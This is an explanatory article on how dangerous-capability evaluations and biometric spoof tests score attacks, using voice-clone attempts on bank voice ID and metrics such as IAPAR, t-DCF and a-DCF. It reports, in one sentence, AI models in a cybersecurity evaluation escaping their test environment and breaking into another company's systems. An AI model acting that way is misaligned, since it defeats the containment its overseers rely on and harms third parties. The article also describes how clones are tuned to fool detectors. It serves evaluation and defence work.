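# Measuring AI misuse capability by whether an attack succeeds or by how convincing the output looks

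## What is the difference between a convincing output and a successful attack?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The tester gives a task either to the model or to people who can use the model for help, then scores the result. According to the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, companies and governments rely partly on these tests in decisions about releasing models.

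Developers test their own models before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research among the threats they commonly plan for. Companies have also begun to set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model must get extra scrutiny and protection. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

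Governments also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a state research body, began evaluating advanced models in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 systems. The Institute's methods range from automatically graded question sets to simulated computer networks that an AI agent must navigate. Independent testers include METR, a non-profit whose method the Institute borrowed to measure the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete.

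Scores from these tests often measure output realism, which is how genuine or competent an AI output appears. A human or automated judge reads a plan or listens to a voice and rates it. For an attack to succeed, the voice must also get past a bank's security, or the plan must work in a laboratory. End-to-end attack success is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim against the whole chain of defences tested.

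### From a cloned voice to a loss

Several banks let telephone customers prove their identity by saying "my voice is my password". In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the BBC reporter Shari Vahl tried to get into her own accounts at Santander and Halifax with a clone of her voice, which an expert had made from a radio interview. An attack like this has several stages, and a tester could score it at any of them.

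| Stage | What can stop the attack | What a tester can score |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the AI tool | The developer's refusals and monitoring | Share of harmful requests the tool fulfils |
| AI output | Nothing yet | How real the voice sounds, or how often listeners take it for the customer |
| Spoof detector | Software that decides whether the sample is genuine or fake | Share of fakes it passes as genuine |
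| Matcher | Software that decides whether the sample belongs to the claimed person | Share of fakes it attributes to the customer |
| The bank's other checks | Phone number, date of birth, extra checks on some requests | Share of attempts that reach the account or move money |
| Loss | Nothing; the harm has happened | Money stolen, number of victims |

Vahl's colleagues struggled to tell the clone from her. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran a larger listening test with 604 listeners and clones of 220 speakers. One group of listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" for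 only 11% of pairs, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. The other group heard single clips and labeled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly identified the clones about 61% of the time.

Clones from the same tool fooled listeners four times in five on one question and about two times in five on the other. Measured realism therefore depends on which question listeners are asked, even before anyone tests whether the clones work in an attack on a bank.

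Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked 50 listeners to rate how real each voice sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and found that clones can sound as real as human voices, but no more so. They had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, so the ratings apply to cleaner speech than most people hear on a phone line. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) is closer to an actual fraud because its human and AI voices read identical scam-call scripts. But its listeners only label each voice and state how confident they are. They are never asked for money, so the study doesn't measure whether the scam would succeed.

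A voice ID system applies a different test. In biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, voices or other traits, a spoof is a fake used to deceive the system, such as a mask, a replayed recording or a cloned voice. The spoof detector and the matcher in the table are the two components that can stop a spoof, and either can fail without the other. A matcher alone is poorly suited to rejecting a good clone, because the clone does resemble the customer's voice.

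*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes one of a series of public challenges in which research teams build defences against fake speech. The organisers' own voice matcher coped well with ordinary strangers. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, it wrongly accepted about 5% of other people and wrongly rejected about 5% of true speakers. Its error rates were much higher when the other voices were spoofs. Teams could enter a spoof detector alone or a complete system, and the organisers scored these separately. The contributors who made the fakes had deliberately made many of them hard to catch, tuning them against stand-in detectors and matchers to fool software rather than human listeners.

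Santander and Halifax both accepted Vahl's voice clone. She first played it down the phone through studio speakers, and later got in again with ordinary equipment at home. She does not report whether either bank runs a spoof detector, and a caller cannot tell which component failed, so her test measured the voice check as a whole.

Vahl also rang from the phone number that the bank had on file, so a criminal would have needed to steal her phone and keep it unlocked as well as pass the voice check. IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023) describes an earlier test at Lloyds Bank, where the reporter Joseph Cox got into his own account after several attempts and a few tweaks. Besides the voice, he had to supply only his date of birth, which is much easier for a criminal to get than an unlocked phone. Both of Vahl's banks replied that voice ID is one layer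 among several. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a British ruling on a customer complaint, also describes voice recognition as one of a number of measures that Halifax and other banks have against impersonation. Banks change these layers over time, and American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that bankers are working on stepped-up verification, meaning further proof of identity on top of the voice or face.

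Vahl took no money, so whether her attack succeeded depends on what the attacker wanted. Emptying the account would have taken more work, but an attacker who wanted to read recent transactions might already have had enough. Such details can help a scammer seem legitimate. Vahl mentions a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew what was in her account.

Santander also told Vahl that it had seen no fraud as a result of voice ID. This is weak evidence about the last stage, which matters most. Institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment, according to the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, and systematic figures are scarce. Large losses do occur. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. The size of the loss alone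 does not show which defence failed or how convincing the fake had to be.

### Safeguards, threat models, uplift and proxies

Different people are responsible for the defences in the table. Developer safeguards, such as refusals or usage monitoring, are those the developer builds into or around the AI model. Downstream safeguards are defences outside the model that an output must get past before it does harm, such as the bank's identity check or controls on the materials that a biological attack would require. Improving one kind of safeguard does not necessarily improve the other. The UK AI Security Institute found that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's protections as they had needed for a model released six months earlier. That is real progress by developers, but it does not affect whether a bank's software can recognise a clone.

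Any claim about attack success also needs a threat model, meaning a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and which defences they face. Vahl's test has one, although she never sets it out explicitly. The attacker has the customer's unlocked phone and a recording of her voice, and wants to get into her account by telephone. Without the phone, the test would measure something else.

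*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, would build evaluations around this sort of statement. Musheno pictures the harmful outcome as a gate and the attacker's resources as a ladder towards it. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few. AI can supply some of the missing ones (information, code, troubleshooting) but not others, such as physical materials. On this view, an impressive skill is dangerous only if it brings a particular actor closer to a particular harm.

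That comparison measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for uplift to become a core safety metric. An attack can succeed without uplift. For example, if a plain recording of the customer opened the account as easily as a clone did, the clone would provide no uplift even if it succeeded every time.

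Evaluators can rarely observe the harm they care about, and in the worst cases they must not cause it. Instead they use a proxy, a measure that stands in for the harm because it is cheaper, safer or quicker to obtain. How realistic an output looks and whether an attack succeeds against a test copy of a bank's security system are both proxies, but the second is closer to the actual harm.

Two biology studies of AI uplift show how much the choice of proxy can matter. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with a frontier AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. CSIS compares this with a trial in which 153 people did physical laboratory work, where AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage task. The results do not contradict each other, since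 the tasks differed and a trial of 153 people can miss a real effect. Still, someone who saw only the protocol result would probably have expected a clearer gain in the laboratory.

### Two meanings of "attack success rate"

"Attack success rate" means different things in chatbot testing and biometrics. For chatbots, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as having drawn undesirable behaviour out of the model. This usually means that the model complied with a harmful request, so the rate measures a developer safeguard. In biometrics, an attack succeeds when the system under attack accepts the fake, so the rate measures a downstream safeguard.

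A fraudster who persuades a chatbot to write a scam script has succeeded in the chatbot sense before any victim answers the phone. In his test at Lloyds, by contrast, Cox deceived only the bank's system. ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning, cloned his voice without refusing after he uploaded a recording of it. Even the biometric figure may not measure end-to-end success, because a later check may block the payment after the bank accepts the voice.

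Two success rates can also be hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, and under what conditions the attacker works. The judge, which may be a person, another AI model or a simple search for certain words, adds further error because it only approximates the tester's definition of success. The researchers liken careless use of these rates to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Nobody would accept that comparison in medicine, but they find similar mismatches in well-cited work on chatbots.

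One of their concerns, how to add up repeated attempts, also applies to voices. Cox's clone failed before it worked, so his success rate was low counted by attempt but one out of one counted by attacker. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 65% for ten attempts. A bank that locks the account after three failures reduces this to about 27%, so a rule about retries can matter as much as the quality of the clone.

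### What each score is good for

Measuring realism has several practical advantages. Barrington and colleagues paid their listeners $5 each, or roughly $3,000 for all 604, and put no bank's security at risk. Anyone can repeat such a test when a new voice model comes out. Trials of real attacks are harder to arrange and can go badly wrong. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

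Realism also directly affects harm when the last safeguard is a person. Someone who answers a call in a relative's voice has to judge by ear whether the voice is synthetic and whether it matches the relative's, as the spoof detector and the matcher do in software. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* cites the 80% listening result as a sign of "heightened risks of impersonation". That inference is reasonable for such calls but much weaker for a bank that analyzes the voice with software and has a phone number to check. The report uses "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

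Attack success is closer to the harm than convincing output is, but each result depends on the defence and attacker tested. Vahl's result covers one voice, two banks and a caller with the right phone. It proves that the attack was possible, but gives no success rate for other customers, other banks, or the same two banks after they change their checks. A weak defence can raise the success rate, and a clumsy attacker can lower it. Anyone assessing how dangerous a new AI model is therefore has to choose between scoring how convincing its output is, which is easy to repeat for the next model but may not predict harm, and measuring attack success, which is closer to harm but may not hold for other defences or attackers.

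## How do biometric tests score whether a spoof works?

A biometric laboratory measures how often a spoof works by making many spoofs with the same method, presenting them to a system and counting how many it accepts. Vahl made too few calls to measure this rate.

Ordinary accuracy figures do not measure whether a spoof works. The false accept rate is the share of strangers' attempts that a system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of the right person's attempts that it rejects. The strangers in these tests use their own faces or voices and do not try to impersonate anyone, so a phone could reject 49,999 of 50,000 strangers and still unlock for a photograph of its owner. Google added spoof measures to its phone software because neither rate accounts for an active attacker, according to the Android Developers Blog (2018).

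### Three levels of evaluation

The international standard for spoof testing, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), covers presentation attacks, in which the attacker presents a spoof to the system's camera, microphone or other sensor. It does not cover injection attacks, which bypass the sensor and feed fake data directly into the system.

A laboratory that follows the standard can test the spoof detector alone, the equipment that captures the sample, or the full system including the matcher, and each has its own measures.

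| Level | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Spoof detector | APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of spoofs of one species that the detector wrongly classes as genuine |
| Spoof detector | BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector wrongly classes as attacks |
| Data capture | Acquisition rate | Share of spoofs of one species from which the equipment gets a sample of sufficient quality |
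| Full system | IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Share of impersonation attempts of one species that the detector and matcher together accept |
| Full system | RIAPAR (relative impostor attack presentation accept rate) | IAPAR plus the false reject rate, at the same decision threshold |

An attack species is a class of spoofs made by the same method but copied from different people, such as fake fingerprints made of one material with different ridge patterns. Laboratories calculate APCER and IAPAR separately for each species, because a system that stops every spoof of one kind may stop almost none of another.

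The acquisition rate measures how often a fake gets the sensor to produce something for the rest of the system to judge. Some fakes fail at this stage. ISO/IEC give the example of a fingerprint reader that does not react because the fake is not realistic enough. A high acquisition rate does not mean that attacks succeed, because the system may still reject what the sensor produced.

IAPAR applies to attackers who want the system to take them for somebody else. For people who want to avoid being recognized, the standard has a separate measure, the share of attempts that the system rejects, because rejection is their goal. For example, someone under pressure to unlock their own phone might disguise a fingerprint so that the phone stays locked.

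### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory presents 1,000 spoofs of one species to a face recognition system. The spoof detector passes 40 of them as genuine, and the matcher matches 10 of those 40 to the person being impersonated. The APCER is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, and the IAPAR is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.

Only the IAPAR measures attack success. The other 30 spoofs deceived the detector but failed because the matcher rejected them. The APCER alone does not determine the IAPAR. With the same APCER, the IAPAR could have been anywhere from zero, if none of the 40 had matched, to 4%, if all of them had. When a system requires both the detector and the matcher to accept a sample, the detector's error rate is only an upper limit on the attack success rate.

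"Full system" here means the full biometric system. The ISO/IEC standard excludes "overall system-level security", so the IAPAR does not account for a bank's checks on the caller's phone number or date of birth. It equals the end-to-end attack success rate only when there are no other checks, as with a phone that unlocks as soon as it recognises a face.

A system could achieve an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everybody. The 2023 edition of the standard therefore added RIAPAR, which also counts rejections of legitimate users. Suppose the same system receives 10,000 genuine attempts and rejects 400 of them. Its false reject rate is 4%, and adding that to its IAPAR of 1% gives a RIAPAR of 5%. Both figures must come from the same decision threshold, which is the score a sample must reach before the system accepts it. Otherwise a vendor could quote the spoof figure from a strict setting and the rejection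 figure from a lenient one.

According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*, the company ID R&D, whose own products detect spoofs, argued that APCER and BPCER alone make it hard to judge how a product will work in practice. RIAPAR improves on them in this respect, but it is crude because it adds percentages of two different groups and weights them equally. A system that accepts 4% of spoofs and rejects 1% of customers has the same RIAPAR, 5%, as one that accepts 1% of spoofs and rejects 4% of customers, though few banks would be indifferent between the two.

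### Why speech researchers moved away from the equal error rate

Voice-spoofing researchers had already worked on the weighting problem. The 2015 and 2017 rounds of their public ASVspoof challenge ranked spoof detectors in isolation by equal error rate. A detector scores each recording and rejects those that fall below a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more spoofs but also rejects more genuine speech. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of spoofs accepted equals the share of genuine speech rejected, so lower is better.

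Testing detectors in isolation let teams take part without expertise in speaker recognition. It also avoided having to choose how to combine a detector with a matcher, when nobody yet knew the best way. But Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues argued in *t-DCF* (2018) that a detector with a lower equal error rate does not necessarily make the combined system more reliable.

Their main argument starts from the fact that some spoofs can do more harm than others. If a fake voice sounds entirely natural but nothing like the customer, the detector will probably miss it, but the miss will do almost no harm because a good matcher will reject the voice anyway. If the matcher nearly always accepts a fake, the detector is the only real defence. The equal error rate counts both misses equally. Realism scores have a similar problem, because a listener who rates only how natural a voice sounds would give the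 harmless fake a high score.

The equal error rate also corresponds to a threshold that few businesses would choose, because a sensible threshold depends on how common spoofs are and how much they cost. Almost everyone who calls a bank is a customer, so a small rise in wrongful rejections affects many people, while spoofs are rare but expensive.

To test whether a new measure would change the rankings, Kinnunen and colleagues rescored the ten best entries from each challenge, pairing them with a shared matcher. When they assumed that one attempt in 1,000 was a spoof, the detectors scored about the same. When they assumed a higher share, the gaps widened and some entries changed places, although the top entry from the 2017 challenge stayed first. This is moderate evidence for switching to the new measure. The ranking by equal error rate was not meaningless, but it depended partly on an arbitrary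 threshold.

### The t-DCF, term by term

The replacement was the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), the average cost of errors made by a spoof detector and a matcher working together. It extends a cost function that the US standards institute NIST had used since 1996 to evaluate speaker recognition without spoofs. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) sets out a simplified version. The detector screens callers first, and the matcher checks those who pass. The system accepts a caller only if both components do.

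Three kinds of caller can arrive: a customer, a stranger who uses their own voice, and an attacker with a spoof. The formula has one term for each:

t-DCF = C<sub>miss</sub> × π<sub>tar</sub> × P<sub>miss</sub> + C<sub>fa</sub> × π<sub>non</sub> × P<sub>fa</sub> + C<sub>fa,spoof</sub> × π<sub>spoof</sub> × P<sub>fa,spoof</sub>

- The priors π<sub>tar</sub>, π<sub>non</sub> and π<sub>spoof</sub> are the expected shares of customers, strangers and spoofs among all attempts. They add up to 1.
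- The costs C<sub>miss</sub>, C<sub>fa</sub> and C<sub>fa,spoof</sub> are the losses from rejecting one customer, accepting one stranger and accepting one spoof.
- P<sub>miss</sub>, P<sub>fa</sub> and P<sub>fa,spoof</sub> are the combined error rates, meaning how often detector and matcher together make each mistake.

The combined rates come from the error rates of the detector and the matcher. For example, a detector might reject 2% of genuine voices and pass 4% of spoofs, while the matcher that follows it rejects 2% of customers and accepts 1% of strangers and 25% of spoofs.

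A customer fails if the detector rejects the voice, or if the detector passes it and the matcher rejects it, which happens in 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.96% of cases. A stranger gets in if the detector passes the live voice and the matcher wrongly accepts it, which happens in 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98% of cases. A spoof has to get past both components, so its success rate is 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%. After rounding, these figures match the earlier example's APCER of 4%, IAPAR of 1% and false reject rate of 4%.

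Kinnunen and colleagues based the priors and costs on an imagined bank. Wrongly rejecting a customer costs 1 unit, and accepting a stranger or a spoof costs 10. In one of their settings, 5% of attempts are spoofs, and customers make up 99% of the rest.

| Error | Prior | Cost | Combined error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rejected | 0.9405 | 1 | 0.0396 | 0.03724 |
| Stranger accepted | 0.0095 | 10 | 0.0098 | 0.00093 |
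| Spoof accepted | 0.05 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00500 |
| t-DCF | | | | 0.04317 |

The average loss is about 0.043 units per attempt. Rejected customers account for 86% of that, even though each accepted spoof adds ten times as much loss as a rejected customer, because customers far outnumber spoofs.

Without the detector, the matcher would accept 25% of spoofs, and by the same arithmetic the average loss would more than triple, to 0.145. But if only one attempt in 1,000 is a spoof, the system loses 0.040 units per attempt with the detector and 0.023 without it, because wrongly rejecting customers adds more loss than catching the few spoofs prevents. With this matcher and detector, using the detector reduces the average loss only when more than about one attempt in 125 is a spoof.

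So the result depends heavily on π<sub>spoof</sub>. In their 2018 paper, Kinnunen and colleagues conceded that there is no way to determine how often spoofing really happens, since the research would hardly be needed if attacks could be reliably detected and counted. The evaluator therefore has to choose a value, which is unrelated to the proportion of spoofs in the test data. The synthetic-speech part of the 2019 challenge contained nearly 64,000 spoof trials and about 5,400 customer trials, whereas in the bank example customers outnumber spoofs by almost 19 to 1.

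A raw cost such as 0.043 is hard to interpret, so researchers usually divide it by the cost of a useless system. Kinnunen and colleagues compare such a system to a lock that opens with any key or with none. In the bank example, the cost per attempt is 0.595 if the system accepts everyone and 0.9405 if it rejects everyone. Dividing by the lower of the two gives a normalised t-DCF of 0.073. A value above 1 would mean the bank would do better with no system.

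Challenge organisers have mostly used a restricted form, in which they supply a fixed matcher and the teams build only the detector. The matcher's error rates are then constants. With the numbers above, the cost is 0.020 + 0.921 × (the detector's error rate on genuine speech) + 0.125 × (its error rate on spoofs). The 0.020 remains even with a perfect detector, because the matcher makes its own mistakes. The 0.125 depends on how often the spoofs fool the matcher. If the matcher accepted only 1% of them instead of 25%, this weight would drop to 0.005, and a detector that missed these mostly harmless fakes would be penalised much less.

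Published figures are often minimum costs, calculated at the best threshold for the test data. Finding that threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake, which a bank using the detector would not know. Kinnunen and colleagues also tried setting the detector's threshold on separate development data, as a real operator must. For one of the two leading detectors of synthetic speech in 2019, the normalised cost rose from 0.037 to 0.326. The minimum cost is still useful for comparing how well detectors can separate fake from genuine speech, but an operator should not expect to achieve it.

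### When detector and matcher fail together

Multiplying 4% by 25% to get 1% is valid only if the two components' errors are independent, meaning that a spoof that fools the detector is no more likely than any other spoof to fool the matcher.

Kinnunen and colleagues give several reasons to expect the detector and the matcher to be roughly independent. The two do different jobs, often analyse different features of the sound and may come from different companies that trained them on different data. But the researchers assume independence mainly for convenience, because it lets them combine one party's measurements of the detector with another's measurements of the matcher, even if the recordings differ. They accept that errors on the same recording can be related and leave the size of the effect to later work.

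The error from assuming that the two components fail independently could be large. Suppose the matcher accepts 250 of the 1,000 spoofs, as before, but the best clones tend to deceive both components. Of the 40 spoofs that pass the detector, 30 now match instead of 10. Each component's own error rate is unchanged, so the t-DCF, which multiplies these rates, still implies that 1% of spoofs succeed. The actual figure is 3%, and the true average loss is 0.053 instead of 0.043. A laboratory that measured IAPAR directly would see the difference, because it would count the spoofs that pass both components.

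### One score for any design

The t-DCF also can't score some newer systems. It requires separate scores from a detector and a matcher, and assumes that the system accepts a voice only when both approve. These newer systems do both jobs with a single model that produces one score.

Organisers of a 2022 challenge for such systems instead used three equal error rates: customers against strangers, customers against spoofs, and customers against both groups together. In *a-DCF*, Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) strongly discourage using the last one. Because it pools strangers and spoofs, the result changes with the number of each in the test set, even if the system behaves the same.

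Their alternative, the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), has the same three terms as the t-DCF, each the product of a prior, a cost and an error rate. But the evaluator gets the error rates by counting the whole system's decisions at a single threshold. The system can use any method to produce its scores, as long as it gives one number per attempt, with higher values for voices that are both genuine and the claimed person's. A conventional pair of matcher and detector can do this too, for example by reporting the matcher's score when the detector passes the voice and the lowest possible score when it does not.

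Counting whole-system decisions also removes the independence assumption. In the case where 30 spoofs got through, the spoof term would use the observed 3%. The a-DCF's spoof error rate is therefore the same kind of quantity as IAPAR, except that speech challenges usually pool different kinds of spoof, while IAPAR covers one species at a time.

Shim and colleagues scored eight systems of different designs on the 2019 synthetic-speech data. The t-DCF could handle only one of them, the conventional pair, and the a-DCF could handle all eight. Two of the single-model systems show how the choice of priors can decide a comparison:

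| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, customers against spoofs | 0.58% | 1.23% |
| Equal error rate, customers against strangers | 1.82% | 1.27% |
| a-DCF with 5% spoofs | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| a-DCF with 1% spoofs | 0.058 | 0.042 |

The first system is better at stopping spoofs, and the second is better at stopping strangers. The first has the lower a-DCF if 5% of attempts are spoofs, and the second does if only 1% are. A buyer who expects many attacks should therefore choose differently from one who expects few. Using the a-DCF at least requires an evaluator to state which buyer they have in mind.

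The ASVspoof 5 challenge soon adopted the a-DCF as the primary score for one of its two main tracks, according to *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024). That paper also uses a smooth version of the a-DCF in training, so that a system learns to lower the score by which evaluators will later judge it.

### The WildSpoof settings

The WildSpoof Challenge, a more recent user, focuses on speech recorded in everyday conditions instead of a studio. Wu, Jung and colleagues (2025) divide it into two tracks in *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*. Teams in one track build speech generators that imitate particular people. Teams in the SASV track (for spoofing-robust automatic speaker verification) build complete systems that should accept the right speaker and reject both strangers and fakes.

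The organisers score the SASV track by a-DCF, with priors of 0.9405 for customers, 0.0095 for strangers and 0.05 for spoofs. They set a cost of 1 for rejecting a customer and 10 for accepting a stranger or a spoof. The t-DCF example used the same values for its imaginary bank, so a system with the error rates in that example would again have a raw cost of 0.043.

Under these settings, rejecting one more customer in every hundred adds 0.0094 to the cost, while accepting one more spoof in every hundred adds 0.005. A team can therefore improve its score by accepting an extra 1% of spoofs if this spares an extra 1% of customers from rejection. That trade-off may suit a bank with many impatient customers and other checks in reserve, but it would be hard to justify for a system that guards something irreplaceable.

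The two tracks also measure different things, since the speech generators are scored on how realistic their output is and the defenders on whether attacks succeed. For the generators, the organisers list automatic estimates of sound quality, how accurately the words come through and how closely the voice resembles the target speaker. They do not rank the generators, and the plan contains no score for how often the generated voices get past the defenders' systems.

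### How much spoofing do certifiers accept?

Certification schemes set separate limits on accepted spoofs and rejected users instead of combining the two in a weighted sum. A product has to stay below both limits, so good performance on one measure cannot make up for poor performance on the other.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes sign-in without passwords, certifies biometric components for phones and similar devices, as well as services that compare a selfie with an identity document. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1, an accredited laboratory tests 14 attack species, six from an easier group called Level A and eight from a harder group called Level B, using spoofs of 15 people. For device components, every species must have an IAPAR of no more than 15% at the two lower certification levels (BioLevel 1 and 1+) and no more than 7% at the two higher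 ones (BioLevel 2 and 2+). The "plus" levels use 245 test users instead of 25 and lower the maximum false rejection rate from 7% to 5%.

Remote face verification has to keep the spoof success rate within 7% for each species, or type of spoof, and within 4% across all attack attempts. The vendor also has to keep one threshold throughout, so legitimate users face the same settings that stop the spoofs.

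Android, Google's phone operating system, sorts biometric unlocking into three classes. Its *Measure biometric unlock security* uses "spoof acceptance rate", which it treats as equivalent to an older name for IAPAR.

| Scheme | Limit across all species | Limit for any single species |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO BioLevel 1 and 1+ | None | 15% |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 and 2+ | None | 7% |
| FIDO remote face verification | 4% | 7% |
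| Android Class 3 (strongest) | 7% | 40% (7% strongly recommended) |
| Android Class 2 | 20% | 40% (20% strongly recommended) |
| Android Class 1 | 30% | 40% (30% strongly recommended) |

Android sets further limits for the two groups of attacks, which in Class 3 are 7% for Level A and 20% for Level B. The class determines how the phone maker may use the biometric. A Class 3 face or fingerprint check can protect other apps and work for up to 72 hours before the phone asks for a PIN or password. Other apps cannot use a Class 1 check, and the phone must ask for the PIN or password again within 24 hours.

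The top levels of both schemes use a 7% limit, but Android applies it to the overall rate and FIDO applies it to each species. Suppose a laboratory tests ten species equally often, nine never succeed, and one in the harder group succeeds 40% of the time. The overall rate is 4%, so the phone can still meet Android's mandatory spoof limits for Class 3, but that one species would make it fail every level of FIDO certification. An attacker who learns which spoof works will use it, so the per-species limit is closer to the risk from a well-informed attacker, while the overall limit is closer to the risk from someone who picks a method at random.

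The schemes also count failed captures differently. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the sensor gets no usable sample from 200 of them, and the system accepts 10 of the rest. Android excludes the 200 failed captures, which gives 10 out of 800, or 1.25%. The FIDO Alliance includes them as unsuccessful attempts, which gives 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Both methods are defensible, because a failed capture may mean that the system stopped the spoof, or it may be bad luck that the attacker can overcome by trying again.

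The Android test counts a species, or kind of spoof, as valid only if it can pass as the enrolled person when the spoof detector is off. Otherwise, a laboratory could report an excellent result by using photographs so poor that the matcher would reject them even without the detector. Before counting attempts, the tester also has to look for the conditions in which each species works best, so that the score measures the system at its weakest point.

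A determined attacker's chance of eventually getting in can differ from either scheme's limit. The FIDO Alliance requires remote face services to allow no more than five verification transactions, but recommends that laboratories turn this cap off during testing. A 7% chance per try becomes about 30% over five independent tries, or less if repeated tries with the same mask tend to fail together. Vendors also tend to aim for spoof success rates well below the scheme's limit, to avoid failing a test by chance.

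No numerical limit applies to injection attacks. A vendor of remote face verification must document its protections, and the laboratory checks that the documents meet the requirement. This gap matters for AI-generated video, which an attacker may find easier to feed into the software than to show to a camera.

The limits come from negotiation as much as measurement. A January 2018 draft of the FIDO requirements allowed systems to accept up to 20% of spoofs for most species and 50% for the others. The 2020 version lowered the limit to 7%, and the 15% level was added a year later as a separate, easier tier. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports the view that Android's limits are too loose and that a system should accept closer to 1% of spoofs to be called strong.

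A limit of 1% would also be much harder to verify. Android recommends making enough attempts to get the margin of error down to five percentage points, so a measured rate of 7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. With ten test subjects and 30 seconds per attempt, those attempts take about 32 hours. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 800 hours.

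## What do spoofing scores assume about the attacker?

A spoof success rate applies only to a particular kind of attacker. Suppose a phone's face recognition system accepts 5% of masks in a laboratory test. That rate applies to someone who can make masks as good as the laboratory's, shows them to the camera and gets as many tries as the testers had. A stranger who tries their own face will succeed much less often. The test doesn't measure how often someone would succeed by bypassing the camera and feeding video directly into the system.

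### Strangers, impersonators and people in disguise

Ordinary biometric tests use strangers who present only their own faces or fingers, whom specialists call zero-effort impostors. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63B-4 (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), sets the rules for logging in to US federal systems. It requires a biometric system to match no more than one zero-effort impostor in 10,000, but states that this rate is not sufficient evidence of identity by itself because it "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

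A deliberate attacker looks for weaknesses and exploits them. ISO/IEC, whose spoof-testing standard 30107-3 defines APCER and IAPAR, explain why ordinary test methods don't carry over to spoofing. People in an ordinary test cooperate, and their mistakes come from lack of practice. If many of them deliberately misused the sensor, the error rates would be almost useless. In a spoof test, the laboratory wants to measure that misuse, and the success rate can change dramatically with the tester's knowledge and experience.

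NIST recommends that systems accept less than 7% of impersonation attempts that use spoofs. A system just under that limit could be almost 700 times as likely to accept a spoof as a stranger's own face.

Deliberate attackers also have different aims. An impersonator wants the system to take them for a specific person, while a concealer wants to avoid being recognised, for example because their face is on a list of banned visitors. A crude mask that resembles nobody is useless to the impersonator but may be all the concealer needs. Requiring a closer match before the system reports an identity makes impersonation harder but concealment easier. Some attackers want to hide their own identity and pass as someone else.

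### How good a spoof should the laboratory use?

A laboratory could make almost any system look secure by attacking it with bad fakes. In ordinary tests the users and equipment largely determine the quality of the samples, but in a spoof test the attacker does. ISO/IEC see no reason to assume any particular level of quality, and point out that a fake can give the sensor a better sample than a real finger or face does.

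When nobody knows how skilled the attacker will be, it may be reasonable, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that the attacker always uses the best possible spoofs. If a system detects 95% of the best spoofs of some kind, it should detect at least 95% of the poorer ones. The laboratory can then set a minimum detection rate without testing the poorer spoofs. That minimum holds only for the kinds of spoof tested, and only if better spoofs really are harder to detect.

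The worst-case assumption also ignores how hard a spoof is to make, so a mask that takes a specialist three months counts the same as a photograph anyone could print in a minute. ISO/IEC addresses this by first measuring success with the best available spoofs, then rating how much effort and expertise each successful one required.

### Rating the effort behind an attack

That rating is called attack potential. ISO/IEC define it as a measure of the capability to attack a product, given the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. The practice comes from Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (19989-3, 2020) applies the framework to spoof detection.

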